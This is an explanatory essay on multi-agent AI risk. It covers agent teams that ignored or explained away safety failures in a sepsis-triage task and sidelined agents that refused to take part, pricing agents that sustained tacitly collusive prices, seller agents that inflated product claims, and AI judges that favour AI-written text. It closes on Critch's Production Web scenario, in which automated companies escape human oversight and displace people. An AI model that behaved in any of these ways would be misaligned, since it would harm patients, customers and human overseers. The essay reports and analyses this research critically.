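In all these experiments the model only names an option, and its choice has no consequences. De Marzo acknowledged to Dolan that the first study had no memory, no stakes and no correct answer, and said he would expect goals or rewards to make coordination easier. That is plausible when agents gain by agreeing, but a goal can also give an agent a reason to resist the majority. An agent that can inspect the accounts has better evidence than a list of opinions, and working agents seldom see a tally of what all the others think.

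In experiments on real tasks, teams of agents can behave worse than their members. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 business tasks. Ten tasks asked for consulting proposals, based on cases in which US regulators had penalised companies, and two involved writing software. On average, the teams met the business goals better but followed the developer's behaviour guidelines less closely.

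Shen and colleagues found that single Claude Opus 4.1 agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. Conformity isn't the obvious explanation for this gap. When some agents in a consulting team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and carried on. Those that refused didn't give in to the majority, but they lost their influence over the proposal. This accounts for only part of the gap, because single agents were still 2.27 points ahead when the researchers left out every refusal.

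*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, looked for the cause. In the study, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The agents are instructed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. They can't do both, because the test set has 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and catching the 27 needed to reach 95% costs an average of at least $1,445 per patient. They therefore have to choose between saving lives and saving money.

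In some runs, one agent built the whole program. In others, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, about 35 for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But more capable models did not have larger gaps in general. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five.

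Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe, and more likely to ignore or explain away a failure they found. The experiment's design supports this explanation over conformity, because the coders shared files but could not message one another, so they had no stated majority to follow. A group chat would be expected to increase conformity, but adding one partly improved the results for two of the models.

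The most reliable remedy was having the manager write down the safety requirements and giving one coder the authority to enforce them across the whole program. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Conformity might need a quite different remedy, such as asking agents to decide before they see the others' choices.

There is good evidence that agents follow majorities when they state opinions, and that teams of individually acceptable agents can act unacceptably. Evidence that conformity causes this team behavior is still missing. An experiment could test this by giving agents a task with real consequences and varying only what they learn about how others behave.

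### What testing whole groups would require

Quadir, of City St George's, University of London, says that safety evaluations almost always test one agent alone and that tests of groups usually use only one group size. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) proposes studying groups at three levels: the rules by which agents respond to one another, the networks they form, and the behaviour of the whole population.

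Response rules are the easiest to test, because one agent is enough. A tester can show it invented lists with different splits, estimate its majority force and bias, and use the map to predict whether a group could get stuck. De Marzo and colleagues found that such predictions held up in simulated groups. All five prompt wordings they tried gave an S-shaped curve, but for some questions a change of wording could move a group into or out of the two-state region. The tester also has to reproduce what agents will see, because a minority can look like a majority if some agents post far more than others.

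Tests of actual groups need several starting points. A tester who began only with an even split would miss all of the trouble in the worked example, because that group ends up 99% acceptable. Tests also need several group sizes, because Flint and colleagues found that some risks may appear only at particular sizes. The number of simulations grows quickly. For a single model and question, De Marzo and colleagues ran 25 simulations from each of seven starting points, or 175 in total. Repeating that for every combination of five group sizes and five wordings would take 4,375.

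Agents' conduct is harder to test than their opinions, because no formula predicts it. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each team design about 30 times per model on the sepsis task and examined the worst runs as well as the average. A small gap on one task did not guarantee a small gap on another, so a company would have to test its own team of agents on the intended work, and retest it after changing the model or the division of labour.

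A company can do this for agents it controls, but agents that meet in a market belong to many companies and run on different models. De Marzo's groups each used copies of a single model. Most pairs of models in the May study leaned the same way on most questions, so mixed groups might behave much like uniform ones, but the study did not test any mixed groups. Testing them would require access to models from rival developers and some record of which agents deal with one another.

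## Pricing software that keeps prices high without an agreement

Pricing is the best-studied case of machines with different owners settling into a practice that costs outsiders money, in this case the customers of competing sellers. Each seller's program sets prices only to earn that seller a profit, yet together the programs can keep prices above the competitive level. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have no agreement and keep prices high purely by responding to one another's prices.

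### The repeated pricing game

Suppose two shops sell similar goods, and each sets a high or low price every week. The table gives invented weekly profits, with the first shop's profit listed first.

| | Second shop high | Second shop low |
|---|---|---|
| First shop high | 10, 10 | 2, 16 |
| First shop low | 16, 2 | 6, 6 |

If the shops set prices only once, each would do better with the low price whatever the other did, and both would earn 6. Setting prices every week changes this because each shop can respond to the other's price the following week. Suppose each shop charges the high price until the other undercuts it, then charges the low price permanently. Undercutting now earns 16 once and 6 a week after that, instead of 10 every week.

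Which is better depends on how much a shop values next week's profit compared with this week's. Call that value *δ*, so that 1 earned next week is worth *δ* today. Keeping the price high is worth 10 + 10*δ* + 10*δ*² and so on, which adds up to 10/(1 − *δ*). Undercutting is worth 16 + 6*δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) shows that the high price is at least as good when

10 ≥ 16(1 − *δ*) + 6*δ*

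which simplifies to *δ* ≥ 0.6. At exactly 0.6, both plans are worth 25. At 0.9, keeping the price high is worth 100 and undercutting only 70. Software that reprices every hour clears this bar easily, because a profit made an hour from now is worth almost as much as one made now.

The retaliation doesn't have to last forever to make undercutting unprofitable. Undercutting gains a shop 6 once, and each later week of low prices costs it 4. If *δ* is 0.95, two weeks of low prices cost 3.8 + 3.61 = 7.41 in today's terms, which is more than the shop gained, so the shops can then return to the high price.

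High prices won't necessarily arise. Two shops that both expect low prices forever have no reason to raise theirs, so low prices are stable too. The high-price pattern is a norm more than a convention, since either shop would gain by cutting its price this week if the other did not retaliate. Buyers are in the same position as the auditor in the earlier game, because they bear a cost that neither shop considers when setting its price.

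### Programs that learned to retaliate

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would find such a pattern by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which each program keeps a table of estimates. Each entry estimates the seller's total future profit from charging a certain price, given the prices both sellers charged in the last round, and no entry measures the effect on buyers. With 15 possible prices per seller, the table has 3,375 entries. Each program starts with no information about the market and cannot communicate with its rival. It chooses prices at random at first and updates one entry after every round, gradually picking the price with the highest estimate more often.

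Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is the profit of a single monopolist. Pairs of programs ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented.

High profits alone don't prove collusion, because programs that had learned badly might also charge too much. To test for it, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round and watched how the other responded. In sessions where both had settled at 1.78, the rival dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next round. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time and typically cost the program that made it 3 to 4% of its discounted profits. As in the shop example, the programs punished a price cut and then returned to high prices,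 though no one had designed them to do either.

The results also vary with the programs' patience roughly as the theory predicts. When the programs valued the next round at only 0.35 of the present one, their profit gain fell to 16%, and about 12% could have come from the coarse list of allowed prices alone. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot retaliate, also priced close to the competitive level.

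The programs coordinated differently from session to session. In just over a quarter of sessions, both settled on the same constant price. In the rest, they settled on different prices or moved through a repeating cycle. Calvano and colleagues attribute this variation to each pair's particular history. Arbitrary conventions also differ between groups because of the groups' histories.

### Language models that avoid price wars

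Unlike Q-learning programs, language models don't need a very long time to learn, and companies have begun to use them for pricing. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) mentions Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu as recent adopters of generative AI pricing tools. The researchers put language models into the same simulated market that Calvano's team had used.

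Two GPT-4 agents set prices over 300 rounds. Before each choice, an agent saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, along with its own sales and profits. It could also leave itself written plans for the next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or that the rival was a machine.

The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the other included a note that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both produced prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices, with total profits close to a monopolist's. A shop owner could easily write either instruction without thinking about competition law.

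Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the first version. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly. Profits from the two studies can be compared on one scale because their markets match. The language model percentages below are calculated from the average profits in the study.

| Sellers | Share of the possible extra profit |
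|---|---|
| Two Q-learning programs | 85% |
| Three Q-learning programs | 64% |
| Four Q-learning programs | 56% |
| Two GPT-4 agents, told that lower prices sell more | 55% |
| Two GPT-5.2 agents, told to protect profit | 43% |

GPT-5.2, a more capable model, therefore took less than GPT-4 did with the same instructions, but the problem persisted. The median run was about 60%, higher than the average.

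Prices may stay high because the agents plan to avoid price wars. Of 239 sentences in their written plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect behaviour, the researchers rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose its prices again. It set substantially higher prices.

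Unlike the shops in the example, the GPT-4 agents kept their prices high when Fish and colleagues told them that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. That instruction should make undercutting more tempting, but the average price only fell from 1.69 to 1.68. The instruction was vague, and a patient seller could accept it and still keep prices high. But the models may also be repeating business advice from their training data and not weighing future losses at all. If so, high prices could survive in markets where in theory they should collapse.

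*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that the outcome depends heavily on the set-up. Two patient agents running the same model kept prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents weakened this effect, though a difference in model size alone did little. An instruction to avoid collusion, without advice on how, was enough to disrupt it.

### German petrol stations

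The best evidence from an actual market comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They had no list of the stations that used pricing software, so they counted a station as an adopter if the way it set prices changed suddenly. Most of these changes happened around 2017, when the software became widely available.

A station might adopt software because its market is already changing, so a simple before-and-after comparison could be misleading. The team therefore used adoption by the station's parent brand as a source of variation, reasoning that head office's decision has little to do with local conditions at any one station.

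Assad and colleagues reported in a 2021 draft that margins rose after gas stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with competitors. If the software had simply predicted demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software but rose by 28% when both did, according to their 2020 working paper.

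Tacit collusion would produce this pattern, though the study could not examine the software itself. The stations may also have bought their software from the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the possibility that users of one program collude through its supplier, an arrangement known as hub-and-spoke collusion. This mechanism would differ from two programs learning separately, and the law treats it differently.

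### Why competition law struggles

Competition law mostly targets agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and sellers who merely watch and respond to each other's prices have made neither. A court examining two Q-learning programs would find no meetings or messages, and possibly no one who knew what the programs were doing.

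Banning the behaviour itself is difficult. Retaliation means cutting prices after a rival does, which competition authorities normally want sellers to do. To enforce a ban on excessive prices, regulators would have to work out the competitive price in every market. Inspecting the agents' instructions would not help much either, since neither version used in the GPT-4 experiment looks suspicious. Fish and colleagues add that a careful merchant could ask ChatGPT whether it would collude, be told no, and then deploy an agent that keeps prices high anyway.

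One alternative is to hold companies responsible for what their software does, whether or not they understood it. Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, seemed to favor this approach in May 2026 when he said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a company can be liable only if it breaks a rule, and no general US rule currently forbids tacit collusion.

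### RealPage and the pricing laws

The largest legal fight over pricing software involves an alleged agreement. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in the case against the property manager Willow Bridge, says that competing landlords gave RealPage daily private data on leases, renewals and occupancy. The software used each landlord's data to recommend prices to the others. The department argues that the landlords broke the Sherman Act in two ways, by sharing that information and by agreeing with RealPage to use a product they knew was likely to align their prices.

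The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and later added landlords as defendants. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage must stop using competitors' private data when it calculates rents. Any private data it uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and it must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts. A court-appointed monitor checks compliance. A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*.

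States are still pursuing their own claims. RealPage says its federal deal leaves them nothing to sue over, but the states disagree, as Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports. Some landlords have settled with states separately. In June 2026, a judge approved a $7 million deal between LivCor and nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

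Renters brought a separate class action in Tennessee against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and managers. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that the court has approved settlements covering people who rented from users of the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling companies deny wrongdoing. Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* notes that the court did not decide who was right, so the settlements leave open whether pooling data in this way is illegal.

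Some states have passed laws on shared pricing software. In October 2025, New York passed a law that bars landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords, and RealPage sued to overturn it the next month. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026, covers all industries. It prohibits firms from using a shared pricing method that draws on competitors' data as part of a conspiracy, and from coercing others into adopting the prices such a method produces.

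These measures suit software that pools rivals' data, because a regulator can find the contract and cut off the data, but they do much less about programs that learn on their own. The agents in the Calvano and Fish experiments received only their rival's posted prices and their own results, so they could meet every data restriction in the RealPage settlement and still keep prices high. Two shops that gave the same language model each other's public prices might fall within California's definition, but they would not break the state's rules without a conspiracy or coercion.

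RealPage is also weaker evidence that machines can harm outsiders unintentionally. People designed the features that limited price cuts, and the government alleges that landlords understood their likely effect. The petrol stations are a better example, if their software did learn separately.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt that the simulated results carry over to real markets. One is that the programs learn slowly. At a middling setting, Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is 97 years of hourly price changes or about 19 months of changes every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulation first, but the simulation would have to imitate its rivals well. Fish and colleagues acknowledge a related objection, that competitors can easily exploit such programs. Calvano and colleagues found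 little room for this once the programs had finished learning, but a company's program may not get that far.

The complaint about training largely doesn't apply to language models, which need none for the task, but the other complaints still do. Most of the experiments have two sellers, and in the Q-learning results each extra seller reduced the profit gain. The gain was still substantial with four sellers, a number at which people in early laboratory studies almost never managed to collude, but many online markets have dozens. The simulated markets are also unusually simple, with sellers who see every price at once and offer one product each. Calvano's team let an extra seller come and go at random, but in a real market high profits attract new sellers, who have a strong incentive to undercut.

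When Fish and colleagues paired an agent that had the profit-protecting instructions with one told that lower prices sell more, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the second earned more than the first. The first agent's owner would then have a reason to change its instructions. Such changes might bring high prices down over time, unless most sellers use the same few models with similar default instructions.

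The sceptics are probably right that separate programs will not quietly raise prices across the whole economy. Their case is weaker for local markets with two or three sellers and visible prices, as with many petrol stations. The evidence for those markets comes from real customers.

### From an overcharge to a loss of control

In the GPT-5.2 experiment, buyers paid about 22% more than they would have under competition. That is a serious overcharge, but most of the buyers' loss goes to other people, the shop owners. The owners can rewrite the software's instructions or switch it off at any time. They may not want to, because it makes them money, but this is an ordinary conflict of interest between sellers and buyers, a kind societies have long experience with.

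Buyers can also still challenge high prices in most of the ways they could before. Renters sued, and landlords and RealPage settled. Willow Bridge's proposed settlement would require it to let the government inspect its pricing code. Legislators passed new laws within a few years of the first complaints. People lose control only if remedies like these stop working, and nothing in the pricing evidence suggests that they have.

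The pricing cases show only that programs pursuing ordinary goals for different owners can reach a stable practice that harms outsiders, and enforce it against each other, without any agreement that a court could find. That is still far from human disempowerment. The gap would be smaller if companies came to trade mainly with each other, so that fewer of the gains reached people, or if the agents that buy on people's behalf favoured offers written by other AI systems.

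## AI systems that prefer what AI has written

AI systems have begun to choose products for people. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) reports that Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can fill a cart and make routine purchases, and that ChatGPT writes buying guides fitted to a user's needs. Sellers and job applicants use language models to write the texts that such systems read. If the systems favour AI-written text, people who write their own will lose sales and jobs for reasons unrelated to what they offer. Many agents would then share a decision procedure because they run on similar models. This would not be a convention or a norm in the strict sense, because no agent has to expect anything of another.

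### Two descriptions of the same thing

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between a human-written and an AI-written description of the same item. The human-written descriptions were an online shop's own text for 109 products, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers, and Wikipedia's plot summaries of 250 films. For the products, GPT-4 reduced each shop description to a list of features, and a model then wrote a new description from that list, so both versions drew on the same facts.

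Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) served as both writers and judges. A judge had to recommend one item from each pair and saw the pair twice, once in each order. For comparison, 13 research assistants, six for each type of item, faced the same choices without knowing who had written each item.

| Items | AI writer | People choosing the AI text | Models choosing the AI text | Gap in points |
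|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% | 53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% | 37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% | 17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% | 11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% | 12 |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% | −1 |

Laurito and colleagues count only the gap in the last column as bias, because people also liked some of the AI texts. The gap is very large for products and modest elsewhere. These figures may understate the models' true preference, since some judges often chose by position, favouring the first or the second text. A judge that chooses this way picks the AI text half the time, which pulls its score towards 50%.

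*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) found no clear evidence that "AI–AI bias" comes from models recognising and favouring their own writing. Żatuchin rebuilt the results from 21,828 individual choices and calculated how often each judge should pick each writer, given how much all judges liked that writer and how much that judge liked AI text in general. Judges picked their own texts only 1.9 percentage points more often than this predicts, with a margin of error that includes zero. All five judges chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin owns a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and says the question bears on his business, but his data are public.

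A shared preference among models is the worse possibility for people who write their own texts, because it puts them at a disadvantage to the users of every popular writing model, whichever model judges them.

### Résumés and cover letters

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found a stronger preference in hiring. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. Each of nine models wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, then chose between its own summary and the original. The researchers measured bias as the rate at which a model picked its own summary minus the rate at which it picked the human one. After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the writing, they found a bias of 67 to 82 percentage points for the larger models. Some later papers quote these figures as the rate at which models picked their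 own summaries, which understates the preference. GPT-4o's 82-point bias means it picked its own summary about 91% of the time.

Between two AI-written summaries the pattern was mixed. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own work, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool held two résumés for each of five candidates, one with the human-written summary and one with a summary written by the judge, and the judge picked four of the ten. The résumés with AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, and their advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

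In the main experiment the judges saw only the two summaries, whereas an employer's system would normally see the whole application. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of seeing more of the application in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine models scored them from 1 to 10. When the judges saw only the letter, the best-liked model had an advantage of 0.45 points over the average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points.

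Even so, the writing tool could change who made the shortlist. In the worst case, the strong candidates all used a small free model that runs on a laptop and the weaker ones all used DeepSeek V3.2. That pushed 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates off the shortlist, in addition to the roughly two who would drop off through random variation in the scores. The experiment compared only letters written by AI, so it doesn't measure the disadvantage of writing without it.

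### Agents that shop

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop in which AI agents picked one of eight products. They then gave a seller's agent the sales figures and had it rewrite one product's description. The product's market share rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average, depending on which model did the shopping. With eight products, an equal share would be 12.5%, so this is a useful gain from changing a few words. But only a quarter of the rewrites produced a statistically significant increase.

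Other quirks of the shopping agents had larger effects. According to *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), the agents in these tests chose a product from the top half of the page 77% of the time. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. A seller could therefore suddenly lose customers without any change in the product, its price or what buyers want.

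Competition to be chosen by these agents can also make descriptions less accurate. In *Toolflation* (2026), seller agents repeatedly rewrote the descriptions of real software tools, and buyer agents chose tools based only on those descriptions. The sellers' instructions didn't mention rivals or honesty. All five models that played the seller ended up writing descriptions that claimed more than the vendors' originals.

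### Reviewers and current models

Some of the most recent evidence comes from scientific peer review, and much of it counts against the idea that AI systems prefer AI writing. AI reviewers are already common. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that 21% of reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine learning conference, were almost fully AI-generated, although the conference forbade it.

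In the simulated reviews in *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers gave AI-written papers higher scores than matched human papers. The researchers asked people to judge the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in favour of the AI paper. The human paper won 56.7% of these judgements and the AI paper 33.3%. This is evidence that the AI reviewers made a real error, but it covers only the most extreme pairs.

Real reviews give less cause for concern. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs. AI-assisted reviews at first seemed especially favourable to AI-assisted papers, but this effect disappears once paper quality is taken into account, as Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues note in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026).

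Leysen and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. They changed only the section in which authors state how they used AI, then collected 23,652 reviews from six AI reviewers. Statements that disclosed AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference. A statement that AI had done all the work lowered the average rating from every reviewer.

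*Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) measured separately how a text and its label affect the scores AI models give. Three current models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, each scored 90 AI-written texts from 0 to 10. Without an informative label, Sol and Argon scored texts from their own model family 0.34 and 0.55 points higher than expected, while Sonnet scored texts from its own family 0.28 points lower. All three gave scores 0.11 to 0.13 points lower when the file name credited an AI model than when it credited a person.

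Current models therefore show no preference for AI as such, though at least two of the three still favor a familiar way of writing. Neither Popov nor Leysen's team compared human and AI versions of the same content, so their results don't show whether the large gap for products persists in current models. Older results are a poor guide to that, because biases can change between model generations. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models, found that the direction of racial bias in résumé screening reversed from one generation to another.

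### Whether AI text is simply better

The models may prefer AI text because it is clearer. Yu (2025) raised this possibility in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, and added that a preference for effective communication might reflect efficiency more than prejudice. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that experts had written most of the human texts, and that people who saw the same pairs favored the AI versions less than the models did.

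The answer depends on how reliable the human comparison group is. Six research assistants per type of item are too few to settle much, and they were not shopping for themselves. A different group could plausibly erase the gaps of 11 to 17 points for papers and films, but is much less likely to erase the 53-point gap for products. The study by Xu and colleagues has a similar weakness, with three human annotators for each comparison, though the models tended to pick their own summaries even where the annotators thought the human one was better.

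Length is a less likely explanation, because Laurito's team asked for abstracts about as long as the originals, and Xu and colleagues set a word range. Style explains more of the preference. In the cover-letter study, measurable features such as readability and similarity to the job advertisement accounted for almost all of the differences between writers. Żatuchin describes an earlier experiment in which rewriting both answers in one style cut judges' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. He also cites work showing that much of the preference is deserved on tasks with checkable answers, because strong judges are often right.

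Kulveit and colleagues accept that style may explain the preference for AI-written text but think this changes little, since a judge that treats a style as evidence of a good product is still making a mistake. That seems right for product descriptions, but less so for cover letters, where closely matching the job advertisement may show that the applicant has read it.

A better experiment would use items that differ in quality, because when both texts describe the same kettle, neither choice leaves the buyer worse off. Researchers could pair an AI description of a worse kettle with a human description of a better one, then widen the difference in quality until the judge switches. The difference at that point would measure the strength of the bias. Pagan's team did something close to this with strong and weak candidates, and a version with human-written letters would fill the main gap in the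 evidence.

### Attempts to correct it

Xu and colleagues told the judge to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The gap fell from 79 to 30 points for Llama 3.3 70B but only from 82 to 61 for GPT-4o. They also had two small models with little bias vote alongside the main judge, which reduced GPT-4o's gap to 30 points. Part of that reduction may come from noise in the added votes, since two voters choosing at random would overrule the judge often enough to halve its gap to 41 points, while making its decisions worse. Adding other strong models to the panel would not help much if they share the same bias.

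Giving the judge more information looks more promising, given the effect of showing the CV. A marketplace could have agents compare prices, specifications and return rates before they read any description.

### How a small preference adds up

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 freelancers have an AI write their offers and 1,000 equally good freelancers write their own. Every offer has to pass five AI filters, such as a marketplace's search ranking and a client's purchasing agent. At each filter, 55% of the AI-written offers and 45% of the others get through.

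| Filters passed | AI-written offers left | Self-written offers left | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 550 | 450 | 55% |
| 2 | 303 | 203 | 60% |
| 3 | 166 | 91 | 65% |
| 4 | 92 | 41 | 69% |
| 5 | 50 | 18 | 73% |

Each filter multiplies the ratio between the two groups by 55/45, or about 1.22, so five filters multiply it by about 2.7. Freelancers who write their own offers end up with about a quarter of the contracts, even though an audit of any one filter would find only a mild preference.

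The example assumes that each filter applies the preference independently. In practice, a second filter with the same preference would mostly receive offers that the first had already favored, so it would have less additional effect. Replacing one filter with an unbiased person would lower the final share to 69%.

Freelancers would probably respond by using AI too. Laurito and colleagues call the cost a "gate tax", which people pay to a model's owner just to be considered. Those who can't afford a good model, or don't want one, would lose contracts and then have less money to compete for the next. AI use is rising. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites an estimate that about a quarter of working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research now contain at least one AI-written passage, up from almost none in 2022. But authors have many reasons to use AI, and that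 figure doesn't show that they do it to get higher ratings from AI.

Later models could prefer AI writing even more strongly. If developers train them on successful applications and best-selling listings, most of those examples will be AI-written. Xu and colleagues warn of such a "lock-in", though they did not test it. A similar process could favour whatever parts of culture machines pass on most easily.

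Employers have a reason to resist a biased filter, because it makes them miss good candidates. The economist Gary Becker argued that under perfect competition such losses would eventually remove the effect of biased employers. But Pagan and colleagues point out that an employer can't see the losses from a biased filter, since rejected candidates never get the chance to prove it wrong.

However, a freelancer who pays for a writing model still gets the contract, because the bias favours a kind of text that people can buy. Laurito and colleagues therefore treat the displacement of people in general as a more speculative scenario, in which companies run by AI compete for the same work and keep the best writing models to themselves.

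## Automated companies that trade with each other: the Production Web

In 2021 Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described how companies run by AI could leave people with no place in the economy. In his story, the Production Web, companies automate one job after another to keep up with their rivals, come to trade mostly with each other, and eventually use up resources that people need to live. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) gives several versions of the story, which all end in human extinction without any single person, company or AI system being the cause.

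### From management software to a closed loop

The story begins with software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct staff in their place. Companies that are slow to adopt it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces even chief executives.

Automated companies also negotiate faster. Those in materials, property, construction and utilities form a trading network with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. One company develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages, and the network can run without outside supplies.

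*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) retells the story and adds that automated companies prefer automated partners because those deals close sooner. If only one company waits for people to sign, it loses business, as with the machine-only format in the game with the auditor.

At that speed, banks run by people cause delays, so the companies switch to purely digital currencies. Regulators who audit the companies then find few records they can follow. Even board members cannot tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them.

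Meanwhile the companies sell people many goods at very low prices, whereas pricing software raised customers' bills. The low prices make it hard to argue in court that the companies do any harm. Critch points to the consumer welfare standard in competition law, under which courts judge a practice by whether it leaves consumers worse off, usually through higher prices.

Once the companies no longer depend on people, less and less of what they do benefits anyone. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are everywhere, well defended and necessary for daily life. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, gradually run out.

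The legal stage is the least convincing. Competition law was never the main protection for drinking water, and environmental regulators can act without proving that anyone paid too much. The story therefore holds only if those regulators also fail, which depends mostly on the claim that they cannot follow what the companies do.

### What changes between versions

Critch's versions differ in who does what and in which order. The fourth involves decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which here are programs that hold money and make deals by themselves.

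| Version | What happens first | Why oversight fails | What stops people from intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management first | Software replaces managers, then engineers | Companies abandon human-run banks | Defended factories that people depend on |
| Engineering first | Software replaces engineers, then managers | As above | As above |
| Banks adapt | Software replaces managers | Banks automate too, and strict countries loosen their rules or fall behind | A shutdown would mean civil war |
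| DAOs | Programs broker deals for a share of the profit | Governments react slowly because the programs seem beneficial | Selective news, gifts, armed drones, fortified factories |
| Critch and Russell's retelling | Software replaces managers | Companies leave few records that people can read | A shutdown risks famine or military conflict |

The companies' objectives also change, from roughly "maximizing production" in the 2021 version to a mixture of profit, size, market share and social status in the 2023 retelling. In the retelling, the software learned these objectives by imitating human business leaders, which is easier to believe because nobody would have to build a machine that values production for its own sake.

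In every version, companies go from less automation to more and people go from more control to less. Competition to produce drives both changes.

### Processes that continue whoever carries them out

Critch calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. A process is robust if it tends to continue when disturbed, and agent-agnostic if it doesn't depend on which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

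A process this stable probably has a control loop, meaning feedback that corrects departures from its course, as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. In the Production Web, the feedback is competitive pressure. If a company keeps its human managers, automated rivals produce more cheaply and take its customers, so it either automates or shrinks. Machines end up managing the money whether banks automate themselves or lose their business to automated rivals.

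This suggests two ways to intervene. One is to change the agents, for instance by giving every AI system a strong preference against displacing people. The other is to change the structure, by reducing competitive pressure or finding more cooperative ways for companies to deal with each other. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary, though he concedes that nobody has worked out how much pressure is tolerable in a given industry. He also notes that changing a whole group's plan can be easier than persuading one member not to go along with it, as when a group has chosen a restaurant.

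The different versions explain the concept but are not evidence for it. One author wrote them all to reach the same ending, so they cannot show that a real economy would reach it by many routes. A commenter on the post also objected that Critch assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient available change. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation.

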